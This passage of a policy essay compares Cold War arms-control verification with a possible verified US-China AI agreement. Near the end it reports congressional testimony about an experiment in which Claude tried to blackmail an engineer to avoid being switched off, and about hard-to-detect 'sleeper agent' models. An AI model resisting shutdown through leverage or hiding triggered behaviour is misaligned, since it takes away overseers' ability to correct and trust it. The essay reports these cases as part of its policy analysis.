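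Some opponents said Moscow was already cheating. The Soviets had declared about 650 SS-20s, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated they had at least 1,000. Senator Jesse Helms accused the Soviets of hiding up to 300. The CIA had estimated fewer than the Soviets declared. The Soviets eventually destroyed 654, and no one has since found a secret force of them, so Helms was almost certainly wrong.

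Better inspection would not have answered many of the other objections. Henry Kissinger doubted that inspections would be reliable, but he also feared that removing these missiles would leave Western Europe at the mercy of larger Soviet armies. Other critics pointed out that Moscow could aim SS-25s at the same targets. An opinion article in the CIA file criticized the administration for having no plan to enforce the treaty, and argued that "even the best verification is meaningless" without compliance.

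Verification mattered in the Senate. Members of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees found problems the administration had missed, and Shultz went back to Geneva to settle them, which delayed the final debate by several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Helms also proposed "killer amendments", demands that look like improvements but are meant to make an agreement fail. One would have delayed the treaty until Reagan certified that the Soviet count of SS-20s was accurate. The Senate set it aside by 81 to 13, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*.

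Four days later, only five senators voted against the treaty and two did not vote, so at least six of the 13 who had sided with Helms over the count must have voted for it. They may have thought the inspections were good enough, or have wanted to go on record as tough before supporting a popular president.

Reagan's reputation probably helped a good deal, because it was hard to persuade Republican senators that he was soft on Moscow. The treaty needed two-thirds of the votes cast, which the Democrats could not supply alone, and at least 40 of the 46 Republicans voted for it. Kenneth Adelman, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, remembered that conservatives had thought Jimmy Carter's talk of eliminating nuclear weapons was "the stupidest thing we'd ever heard". Then, he said, "our hero" went further than Carter. Some of Reagan's loudest critics had never been close to him. Richard Viguerie,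 who with Phillips led the campaign against the treaty, had backed two of Reagan's rivals for the 1980 nomination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement*.

The terms also strongly favoured America. Senate staff estimated that the treaty removed 1,667 Soviet warheads from front-line service and only 429 American ones. Five former defence secretaries and NATO's commander endorsed it.

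One vote can't show how much each of these factors contributed. Many of those 40 Republicans might have voted against the treaty if a Democratic president had negotiated it with the same inspections, or if Reagan had negotiated it without them. The hardened opponents were not persuaded, but they were outnumbered. Inspections seem to have mattered most to senators who were inclined to support Reagan but needed an answer to questions about cheating.

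### Russia's violation

Baker finds no known major failure in the INF verification system, though it did have gaps. Before the signing, Moscow had quietly given some SS-23s, one of the banned missile types, to East European allies, and Washington learned of them only in 1990. The system's largest test came after inspections ended in 2001, when both countries went back to monitoring each other from outside.

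The violation involved a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the United States, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. American intelligence worked this out without inspectors. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied it and accused America of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe.

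Neither diplomacy nor sanctions changed Russia's behaviour. The Trump administration announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. America had detected the violation in time to respond, as Nitze's standard required, but it had no response that Moscow feared. Russian leaders had complained for years that China and other neighbours could build missiles the treaty denied to Russia, so ending it imposed a penalty (*C* in the terms used earlier) close to zero. Some American officials wanted to leave as well, because the treaty did not restrict China.

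The opinion article's warning about enforcement therefore came true about 25 years later. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times essay from the ratification period, had argued that the real deterrent was "the lack of motivation to cheat in the first place". The Soviet Union had little reason to cheat in 1988, because its long-range missiles could cover the same targets. Twenty years later Russia saw more to gain from cheating, and the treaty depended on a penalty that nobody had prepared. An AI agreement would face this problem sooner if the value of cheating rose with each new generation of chips.

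### What carries over to AI

AI chips, like missiles, are objects that inspectors can find and count. Baker points out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which makes a list of data centres seem a modest request. But an SS-20 had only one use, whereas the same chip can run a permitted job and then a forbidden one. Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell the banned missile from the permitted one by physical differences, while inspectors in a data centre would need evidence about the computation itself.

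Nitze's argument about hidden missiles also applies poorly to AI. A missile that nobody can test or practise with becomes less reliable every year. A secret data centre might have to work for only a few months, and inspectors would have to find it before its owners could copy the finished model and switch the machines off.

The INF Treaty was also easier to check because it banned a whole class of weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* explains that negotiators even banned cruise missiles with ordinary explosives, partly because inspectors would have struggled to tell them from nuclear ones. An AI agreement could copy this by capping the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose. That would mean giving up more than the INF ban did, since companies expect to make a great deal of money from the harmless models that the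 cap would also stop. Because smaller runs would remain legal, inspectors would have to keep checking that working data centres stayed under the cap. Nitze wanted stricter inspections than the INF Treaty's for the later treaty that limited long-range missiles without banning them.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in overall nuclear strength, but the Soviet Union was well ahead in this class of missile and gave up more than twice as many. In return, the United States gave up the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet territory in about ten minutes. America leads in AI, so by this precedent it would give up more than China, and a hawk could fairly ask what China would give up that frightens Americans as much as the Pershing II frightened Moscow. There is no obvious answer unless American leaders believe that a Chinese superintelligence could escape everyone's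 control or that China is about to overtake them.

Gorbachev also wanted an agreement badly enough to give up 239 new SS-23s, although his government said their range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. His generals resented the concession. Xi Jinping has accepted talks and an incident channel but has conceded nothing on that scale. The Chinese military strategists whom McGuire describes count such concessions among the causes of the Soviet decline.

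## Arms agreements where verification failed to win consent

Reagan's missile treaty had both strict inspections and Reagan's backing, so it is hard to tell which won consent. Four other cases help separate the two factors: the partial test ban of 1963, the Senate's rejection of a full test ban in 1999, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In some of these cases governments held out for better verification, and in one they signed without any.

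### Three inspections or seven

Governments can detect a nuclear test in the air or the sea from far away, but a test deep underground gives no distant sign except a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. When American, Soviet and British experts met in Geneva in 1958 to plan how to police a test ban, only one fully contained underground test had taken place, as Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

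The experts hoped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should rise at every seismic station, while in an earthquake it rises at some stations and sinks at others. But background noise often hid the first movement, and then only a visit to the site could determine the cause.

The number of visits depended on how many earthquakes looked like explosions, and American estimates were far too high. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. The true number was about zero. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Air Force scientists had begun to doubt their data, but the work was so secret that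 nobody found the error for several years.

One mistake was in estimating a bomb's yield from the tremor it caused. Romney used the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *m* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons. In 1960 Washington proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula meant about 19 kilotons. At what became the main Soviet test site, the relation was closer to *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so the proposal would have banned tests above 2.5 kilotons there, a much tighter limit than Washington realised. Moscow accepted the threshold but not the inspections that came with it.

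Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity, or "big hole", would shake the surrounding rock without crushing it, and that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. This is called cavity decoupling. A White House panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent size was more likely. The hole would also be hard to dig. Engineers who wanted a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons expected to need a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, and they weren't trying to keep the project secret.

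The United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 it wanted seven, and Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed that American negotiators had told his side two to four would be enough. The *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow instructed diplomats to say that the United States had never meant to give that impression. Three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, neither number came from a seismologist.

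A rough calculation shows how much difference it made to have seven inspections rather than three. American officials by then expected 10 to 15 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. Suppose there were 12, that one was a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of catching it, and seven would have a 58 per cent chance. If the Soviets needed four tests to learn anything useful, the chance of catching at least one would be about 75 per cent with three inspections and 99 per cent with seven. So three might have been enough to catch a serious programme, but not a single test.

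Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five. To reach that number, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that Khrushchev could keep his limit of three for the country as a whole and allow two or three more in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands alone. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in these remote areas, and there was little there for a spy to see. Wiesner thought this arrangement would deter cheating about as well as five or six inspections anywhere in the country.

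Agreement on inspections probably wouldn't have saved the full ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Richards and Zavales conclude that a full ban would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if the two sides had agreed on a number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought American superiority depended on continued testing, so no number of inspections could have met their objection.

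The negotiators therefore left underground tests out. Each side could check the other's compliance with the rest of the ban without inspectors, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, which was a gain for public health. But six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, and Richards and Zavales find little sign that the treaty slowed weapons development.

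Seismologists meanwhile found a much better way to identify explosions. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong deep waves, the earthquake's surface waves are, on average, more than six times as large. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. Much of the improvement came from listening to the underground tests that the treaty allowed, so a full ban might have slowed the research. Even so, the technical problem lasted only about five years, while governments took 33 years to agree on a full ban.

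### Twenty years of preparation and twelve days in the Senate

Scientists did much of the work for that later ban long before anyone was ready to negotiate it. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the effort to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who left a 1973 meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. In July 1976 the disarmament conference there set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts. The group was asked to design a worldwide seismic network, but not to decide whether a ban was a good idea.

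The group's members agreed that each station would send a short summary of every tremor and supply the full recording on request. At first the summaries went by telex over weather forecasters' lines. The group ran its first global trial in 1984. In 1991 it ran a second with full recordings, using data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A third trial, from 1995, tested a single international centre. American and Soviet scientists took part from the first years, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

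When governments began negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests in 1994, they already had a tested monitoring design, and they finished in under three years. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations and for on-site inspections. It is the best precedent for developing verification tools before governments are ready to negotiate, but the tools did not create the political will for a ban. The Cold War had ended, and Washington and Moscow had already stopped testing.

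The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two-thirds. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes two disputes, one about verification and the other about America's own weapons. The CIA could not tell whether Russia was conducting very small tests in the Arctic, and the administration replied that such tests had no military significance. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, argued that confidence in American weapons would decline if the country could never test them again, an objection that better monitoring of Russia would not have addressed.

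Most senators had made up their minds about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty before the hearings began. By the end of September 1999, Senator Jon Kyl and his allies had privately lined up 42 Republicans against it, eight more than they needed to block it. The Senate voted 12 days after agreeing to hold a vote, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who often supported arms control, regretted the "abrupt and truncated" process but voted no. Four Republicans voted for the treaty.

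Monitoring kept improving after 1999. In 2006 the treaty's unfinished monitoring network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than a kiloton. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, said in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty ten years earlier but would be right to vote for it now. He cited the new facts, so better monitoring can change a hawk's mind. But Shultz had long been out of office, and the Heritage Foundation did not change its position. Its paper *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999) opposed ratification just before the vote, and *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 2011) opposed it again. The Senate has not voted on the treaty since 1999.

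The old worry that a country could muffle a nuclear test in a large underground cavity has survived too. On 30 September 2026 the US government set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled test, the kind China's accusers say China conducts in secret.

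Many of the Republicans who voted against the treaty still wanted the United States to refrain from testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). The United States therefore continued to refrain from testing but gave up a chance at the treaty's inspections. It might not have got them anyway, since the treaty takes effect only once 44 named countries ratify it, and several others have not. In September 2026 Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported that 179 countries had ratified the treaty but that it was still not in force. Two months later about 250 experts were in Namibia, Kommersant reported, practising the inspections, which no country has the right to demand until the treaty takes effect.

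### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Richard Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use. The United States therefore had almost nothing more to give up by joining the treaty, and hardly anyone insisted on verification.

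The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors. It could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

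From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add the checks missing from the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits, and face an investigation if another country accused them of cheating. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

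The same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. Daley, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector might learn how a drug company runs its process without learning what the tank held last month. More thorough inspections would have addressed the complaint about weakness but made the one about intrusiveness worse.

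Daley also blames ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls. The administration offered no binding alternative, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. If it had only wanted better inspections, it would probably have proposed some. The convention still has no verification system.

### Inspections without Republican votes

When Barack Obama announced the nuclear agreement with Iran in July 2015, he described verification-first diplomacy almost by name: "This deal is not built on trust; it is built on verification." Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, and to run far fewer of the centrifuges that enrich it. International inspectors could monitor the enrichment plants continuously, centrifuge production for 20 years, and uranium mines and mills for 25, which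 would make it hard for Iran to supply a secret plant.

No Republican senator supported the Iran nuclear deal. In September 2015, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 needed. The inspections may have helped keep the support of the other 42, but they were all members of Obama's party or independents allied with it.

Some objections to the Iran deal were about inspections. In April, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had said he expected access anywhere, at any time, as American negotiators had once demanded of Moscow. The final text let Iran delay entry to an undeclared site for up to 24 days. Traces of uranium are hard to remove in that time, but a team doing computer modelling or testing conventional explosives could leave with its equipment before inspectors arrived.

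Other objections were unrelated to inspection. The main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, after which Iran could legally expand its programme in full view of the inspectors. The deal also did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Donald Trump raised all these objections when he withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

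Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021, and cut back the inspectors' access. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, and afterwards they could not say where it was. The hawks might answer that the deal only postponed the problem, since Iran could have built up its programme legally in the 2030s. But in the meantime they had lost the closest monitoring the programme had ever been under.

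### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, studied the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification*. She argues that American assumptions about verification have shaped the domestic debate in ways that make lasting agreements harder to reach. Better instruments can narrow the range of reasonable answers about how much checking is adequate, but politicians still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Gallagher's CV (2026) records that she ran the government's test-ban task force in 2000 and 2001, after the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, so she was not a neutral observer of that period.

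The 1999 debate supports her thesis well. Senator Arlen Specter, one of the four Republicans who voted for the treaty, told the Senate about a conversation with John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who thought the evidence was adequate for a vote either way. Specter concluded that the choice was "essentially a political question" (Congressional Record, 1999).

Official standards have also changed. Paul Nitze's test for the INF Treaty covered only militarily significant violations. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts that Secretary of State James Baker later added a second test, whether America could also detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. A treaty could therefore fail Baker's test even if its satellite monitoring and inspections were enough to pass Nitze's.

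Opponents can exploit this, and the big hole is the clearest example. The doubt was real, since decoupling does work in principle. An opponent could take the highest estimate of how well it worked, ignore how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret, and call the treaty unverifiable unless inspectors could rule out decoupling. Moscow would refuse inspections on that scale because they looked like spying, and the opponent could then cite the refusal as a sign that Moscow meant to cheat. A killer amendment of this kind is hard to expose because no one has to say anything false.

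The best way to tell whether a demand for stricter verification is sincere is to ask whether the person making it would support the agreement if the demand were met. The Joint Chiefs in 1963 and Schlesinger in 1999 had other reasons to want more nuclear testing, so better inspections would probably not have won them over. A negotiator who suspects this can offer to meet the demand in return for a promise of support. That could fail if the other government won't allow the inspections, but the offer would at least show whether the critic was willing to bargain.

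However, some demands that looked obstructive exposed real defects. In 1960 Moscow proposed that inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor only if seismic stations had located it within an area of 200 square kilometres and it did not seem to be more than 60 kilometres deep. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton bomb about 350 metres under New Mexico. The stations placed it outside the area inspectors could have visited and about 130 kilometres deep, so it would have counted as an earthquake under the Soviet rules.

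The hawks were also right to distrust the testing moratorium that began in late 1958 with no inspections. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time. American laboratories were not ready, partly because Washington had not even let them buy cable. Baker describes how Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while international inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Anyone who complained before 1991 that inspectors saw only what Iraq chose to declare would have been correct, but would have sounded like an obstructionist. Governments later greatly strengthened the inspections.

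### The four cases compared

| Case | What critics demanded | Was it feasible? | Whom did checking persuade? | What did waiting, or not checking, cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Seven inspections a year | Technically, but Moscow refused | Kennedy, but not the Joint Chiefs | More than 1,500 underground tests |
| Test ban, 1999 | Detection of very small tests | Not for the smallest | Four Republicans at most | A chance at on-site inspections |
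| Biological weapons | Nothing in 1972; in 2001, checks that would catch cheats and protect secrets | Probably not in 2001 | Not the Bush administration | A vast Soviet programme, and still no inspections |
| Iran, 2015 | Faster access, permanent limits, curbs on missiles | Faster access perhaps; Iran rejected the rest | Some Democrats, perhaps; no Republican senators | Most of the inspections Iran had accepted |

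The objection that verification causes delay is strongest for the 1963 test ban talks, when Washington based its demands partly on incorrect earthquake counts. Even then, the Joint Chiefs and Khrushchev each had reasons to refuse a full ban that better seismology would not have removed. The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against signing first and checking later, because the governments that signed it in 1972 still had no inspectors in 2026. Refusing to sign might not have helped, though, since Moscow could then have built the same weapons legally.

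Inspections did not win over most of the hawks in any of the four cases, partly because this section covers only failures, so it can't show how often verification succeeds. The 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests counts as a success, since the Senate approved it unanimously in 1990, after the joint experiment in Nevada and Kazakhstan. But by then both countries had been promising to respect the limit for 14 years, so ratifying it required neither to give up anything new.

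## Whether verifiability changes hawks' minds on AI

Votes on arms agreements mix together the effects of who proposed the deal and whether anyone could verify it. Political scientists have tried to separate the two, and have learned a good deal about how the proposer affects support but much less about the effect of verifiability.

### Who signed, and who inspected

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists how each party's senators voted on the main arms agreements since 1945. At least 88 per cent of the Republicans voting supported each agreement signed by a Republican president, while Republican support for agreements signed by a Democrat ranged from 7 to 100 per cent. The table shows some of these figures alongside the kind of verification each agreement relied on.

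| Agreement | Signed by | Main method of checking | Republican senators in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Kennedy (D) | Monitoring from outside | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (R) | Monitoring from outside | 98% |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (R) | Inspectors on site | 91% |
| START I, 1991 | George H. W. Bush (R) | Inspectors on site | 88% |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Clinton (D) | 321 stations and on-site inspections | 7% |
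| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush (R) | Existing START I inspections | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | New on-site inspections | 32% |

Republican support has been lower for agreements with stricter inspections, under presidents of both parties, which is the opposite of what we would expect if inspections won hawks over. This doesn't mean that inspections put Republicans off. Governments tend to insist on inspections when a limit is a serious constraint and they don't trust the other side, and senators also tend to object under those conditions. The Senate had also become more partisan by the time of the later votes. Still, there is no sign in these votes that strict inspections can make up for the Republican support lost under a Democratic president.

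SORT and New START are the closest comparison, since both limited the same long-range American and Russian warheads. George W. Bush's officials negotiated SORT in five months and gave it no inspection system of its own. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The administration answered that the START I inspections would be enough and that relations with Russia were warm. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against Kerry's attempt to strengthen verification, then approved the treaty with no votes against.

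START I's inspection provisions had expired by the time Barack Obama signed New START, so his negotiators wrote new ones. According to Kreps and colleagues, these gave senators more to scrutinize. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26 after months of resistance. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have argued "trust us", but that Republican senators would not accept this from Obama.

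Russia invaded Georgia between the two treaties, and Republicans had more reason in 2010 to deny a Democratic president a victory, so comparing the treaties does not isolate the effect of verification. Even so, Republicans unanimously accepted the treaty with the weaker checks, which fits poorly with the verification-first pitch.

### What a hawk's signature tells a senator

Kreps and colleagues explain the pattern with a formal model. A president knows whether an agreement is safe, meaning that the other country will keep it, but most senators don't. A dove may want to cut weapons anyway and so might sign an unsafe deal, but a hawk would sign only a safe one. Senators can therefore infer from a hawk's signature that the deal is safe.

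Suppose a senator thinks a deal has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If a hawkish president signs it, and the senator is sure that this president would never sign an unsafe deal, the senator's estimate rises to 100 per cent. If the president is a dove who would have signed either way, the estimate stays at 50 per cent. If good inspections then persuade the senator that the chance was 80 per cent before the signing, the estimate for the dove's deal rises by 30 points, but the estimate for the hawk's deal doesn't change because it was already 100 per cent.

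By this reasoning, inspection and a president's hawkish reputation can partly substitute for each other, so a Republican president would need less verification than a Democrat to get an AI agreement through the Senate. Inspection would still matter to a hawkish president, who has to decide whether the deal is safe before signing it.

However, the model can't show how much inspection matters, because it treats verification as one of several things that make a deal safe, along with the other country's aims and general trustworthiness, and never varies it separately. The argument also depends on the audience knowing less than the president, which is true of most voters and many senators. It is less true of specialists who can judge the inspections for themselves, such as former officials like Chris McGuire and committee members who get classified briefings.

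### What it costs to win an endorsement

Specialists matter because their colleagues follow them. During the debate on SALT II, the arms treaty that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that the subject "hurts your head" and that senators look for a colleague they can trust. Several looked to Sam Nunn, a Democrat with hawkish views on defence.

Nunn had some doubts about verification, but his main demand was that the defence budget grow by at least 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the treaty.

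Obama also offered money to win support for New START. He promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he sent the treaty to the Senate, and later raised this to about $85 billion over ten years. His officials mainly courted Jon Kyl, who had organised the opposition to the test ban in 1999. Kyl refused to support the treaty after at least 30 exchanges with them. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed it with the same package on offer.

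Kreps and colleagues call this cost the ratification premium. They argue that other senators can still learn from a bought endorsement, since a well-informed hawk would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one, and everyone can see the concessions. The kind of concession matters for the verification-first case. Carter and Obama offered military spending that their treaties didn't limit, and neither won his endorsement by offering tougher inspections.

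Winning hawks' support for an AI agreement might require similar concessions, such as more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama promised. But Beijing already objects to the chip controls, so tightening them, the concession most likely to please American hawks, could prevent a deal.

### A fictional president and the Arctic

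Presidents choose which deals to attempt, which complicates the study of real treaties. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks used survey experiments to test whether hawks have an easier time making peace. They describe the main experiment in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020).

In April and May 2017, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,200 American adults chosen to resemble the population. They read a story set in 2027 about a fictional President Richards, who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described Richards as a hawk or a dove, and separately as a Republican or a Democrat. Half of the respondents read that Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, while the other half read that nothing had changed. All of them then said whether they approved of how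 Richards was doing the job.

The peaceful gesture raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points when Richards was a dove and by 12 points when Richards was a hawk, which gives the hawk an advantage of about 23 points. With roughly 300 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that estimate is around 11 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China exploited the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more heavily. If China responded in a friendly way, they rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. They also tended to think that a peaceful move was in the national interest if a hawk made it.

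The experiment measures the effect of the messenger but doesn't test verification, because nobody in the story signed an agreement and neither country inspected the other. It also shows that there is little approval to gain. Even the hawk lost support at first, and recovered it only when respondents learned that China had behaved well. A real president would have to wait for that news, which in an AI agreement would have to come from some kind of monitoring.

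A follow-up in November 2019, with 1,455 respondents, came closer to the question of cheating by also varying whether the foreign leader was a hawk or a dove. According to Good Authority, Americans were less willing to approve of reconciliation with a foreign hawk because they didn't trust the other country to keep its side of the bargain. Verification is supposed to relieve that fear. The obvious next step, which this follow-up didn't take, would be to tell half of the respondents that inspectors were in place and see whether this reluctance shrank.

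### Is Trump the right hawk?

Mark Beall and several op-ed writers have urged Donald Trump to make the deal, partly because they believe he could do what Reagan did. Research gives them some support. When Trump was about to meet Kim Jong Un, Mattes and Weeks (2018) argued that his having threatened North Korea might make it easier to sell peace with it at home. But in a companion article, *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) warned that the politics had become more complicated than in Nixon's day.

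It is more doubtful that Trump's backing would reassure hawks about an AI agreement, because his reputation on AI is mixed. Matt Pottinger, for example, has attacked the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A hawk who thinks Trump gives away too much on chips won't take his signature on an AI agreement as proof that it is safe. To persuade such hawks, Trump would need good inspections about as much as a Democrat would.

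Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a deal also depends on whom the hawk is negotiating with. At the end of the Cold War and in the peace between Egypt and Israel, an elected hawk (Reagan, and Menachem Begin of Israel) dealt with a dove who faced no real election (Gorbachev, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt). The hawks could persuade their voters, and the doves were attractive partners because they could make bold offers without having to persuade any voters. These are only two cases, chosen partly because they were famous successes. But if Goldfien is right, a hawk in the White House also needs a dove in Beijing, and Xi Jinping has not so far behaved much like Gorbachev.

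Trump's conduct in autumn 2026 is hard to read as a response to verification. He agreed to a dialogue in September and favoured "minimum guardrails" in November, but neither defined a limit that inspectors could check, so he has not yet had to decide whether to accept such a limit.

### What Republicans asked Mark Beall

The June 2025 House hearing was a small test of how Republican hawks react to hearing the pitch for a verified AI deal in person. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, seven Republicans asked questions after Beall raised the idea. None of them asked how a deal could be verified or said whether a verified one would be acceptable.

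They were concerned about the danger. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said that it could, and that such "sleeper agents" were very hard to find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota thought the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. But he then asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad, and whether too much attention to safety would slow America down.

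Nathaniel Moran of Texas came closest to discussing a limit. He asked Beall to name the red line "where we cannot allow the Chinese to crossover". Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can do its own research and build its successors. Moran agreed and added that America had to win the race. Beall's line would apply equally to American and Chinese laboratories, but Moran had asked only about China. He had also just asked how America could best harness automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same.

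Only one member, the Massachusetts Democrat Seth Moulton, called for an international agreement, and he wanted something like the Geneva Conventions. His reasoning was fairly hawkish, since he assumed that American companies would follow good rules anyway and wanted an agreement to restrain China. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, replied that "we are so far from that at this point". Beall said America needed to know what it wanted on strategic stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out before anyone returned to verification.

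Peter Wildeford, who now works with Beall, called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi (2025) quoted this and agreed that some questions were excellent, but complained that most of the talk was about beating China. The transcript supports both descriptions. Several Republicans were ready to believe that AI could escape control, but this didn't lead them to ask about a deal.

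The committee Republicans' silence on verification is weak evidence that they opposed a verified deal. Each member had five minutes, the hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and Beall had given verification one sentence near the end of his opening statement. He also told Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, that America could accelerate while slowing China down, which probably did little to prepare hawks for mutual restraint. Still, the Republicans had a witness who shared their view of China and was offering them a verified deal, and they used their time on smuggling, energy and state regulation.

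### Checking China and being checked

The same Republicans were enthusiastic about a different kind of verification. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, opened the hearing by promoting the Chip Security Act, a bill he had introduced with other members. It would require "location verification" on advanced AI chips, so that their designers could track them after sale, and would make American companies report any diversion they discovered to the government. Beall supported the bill and cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $2 billion, into China in 2024.

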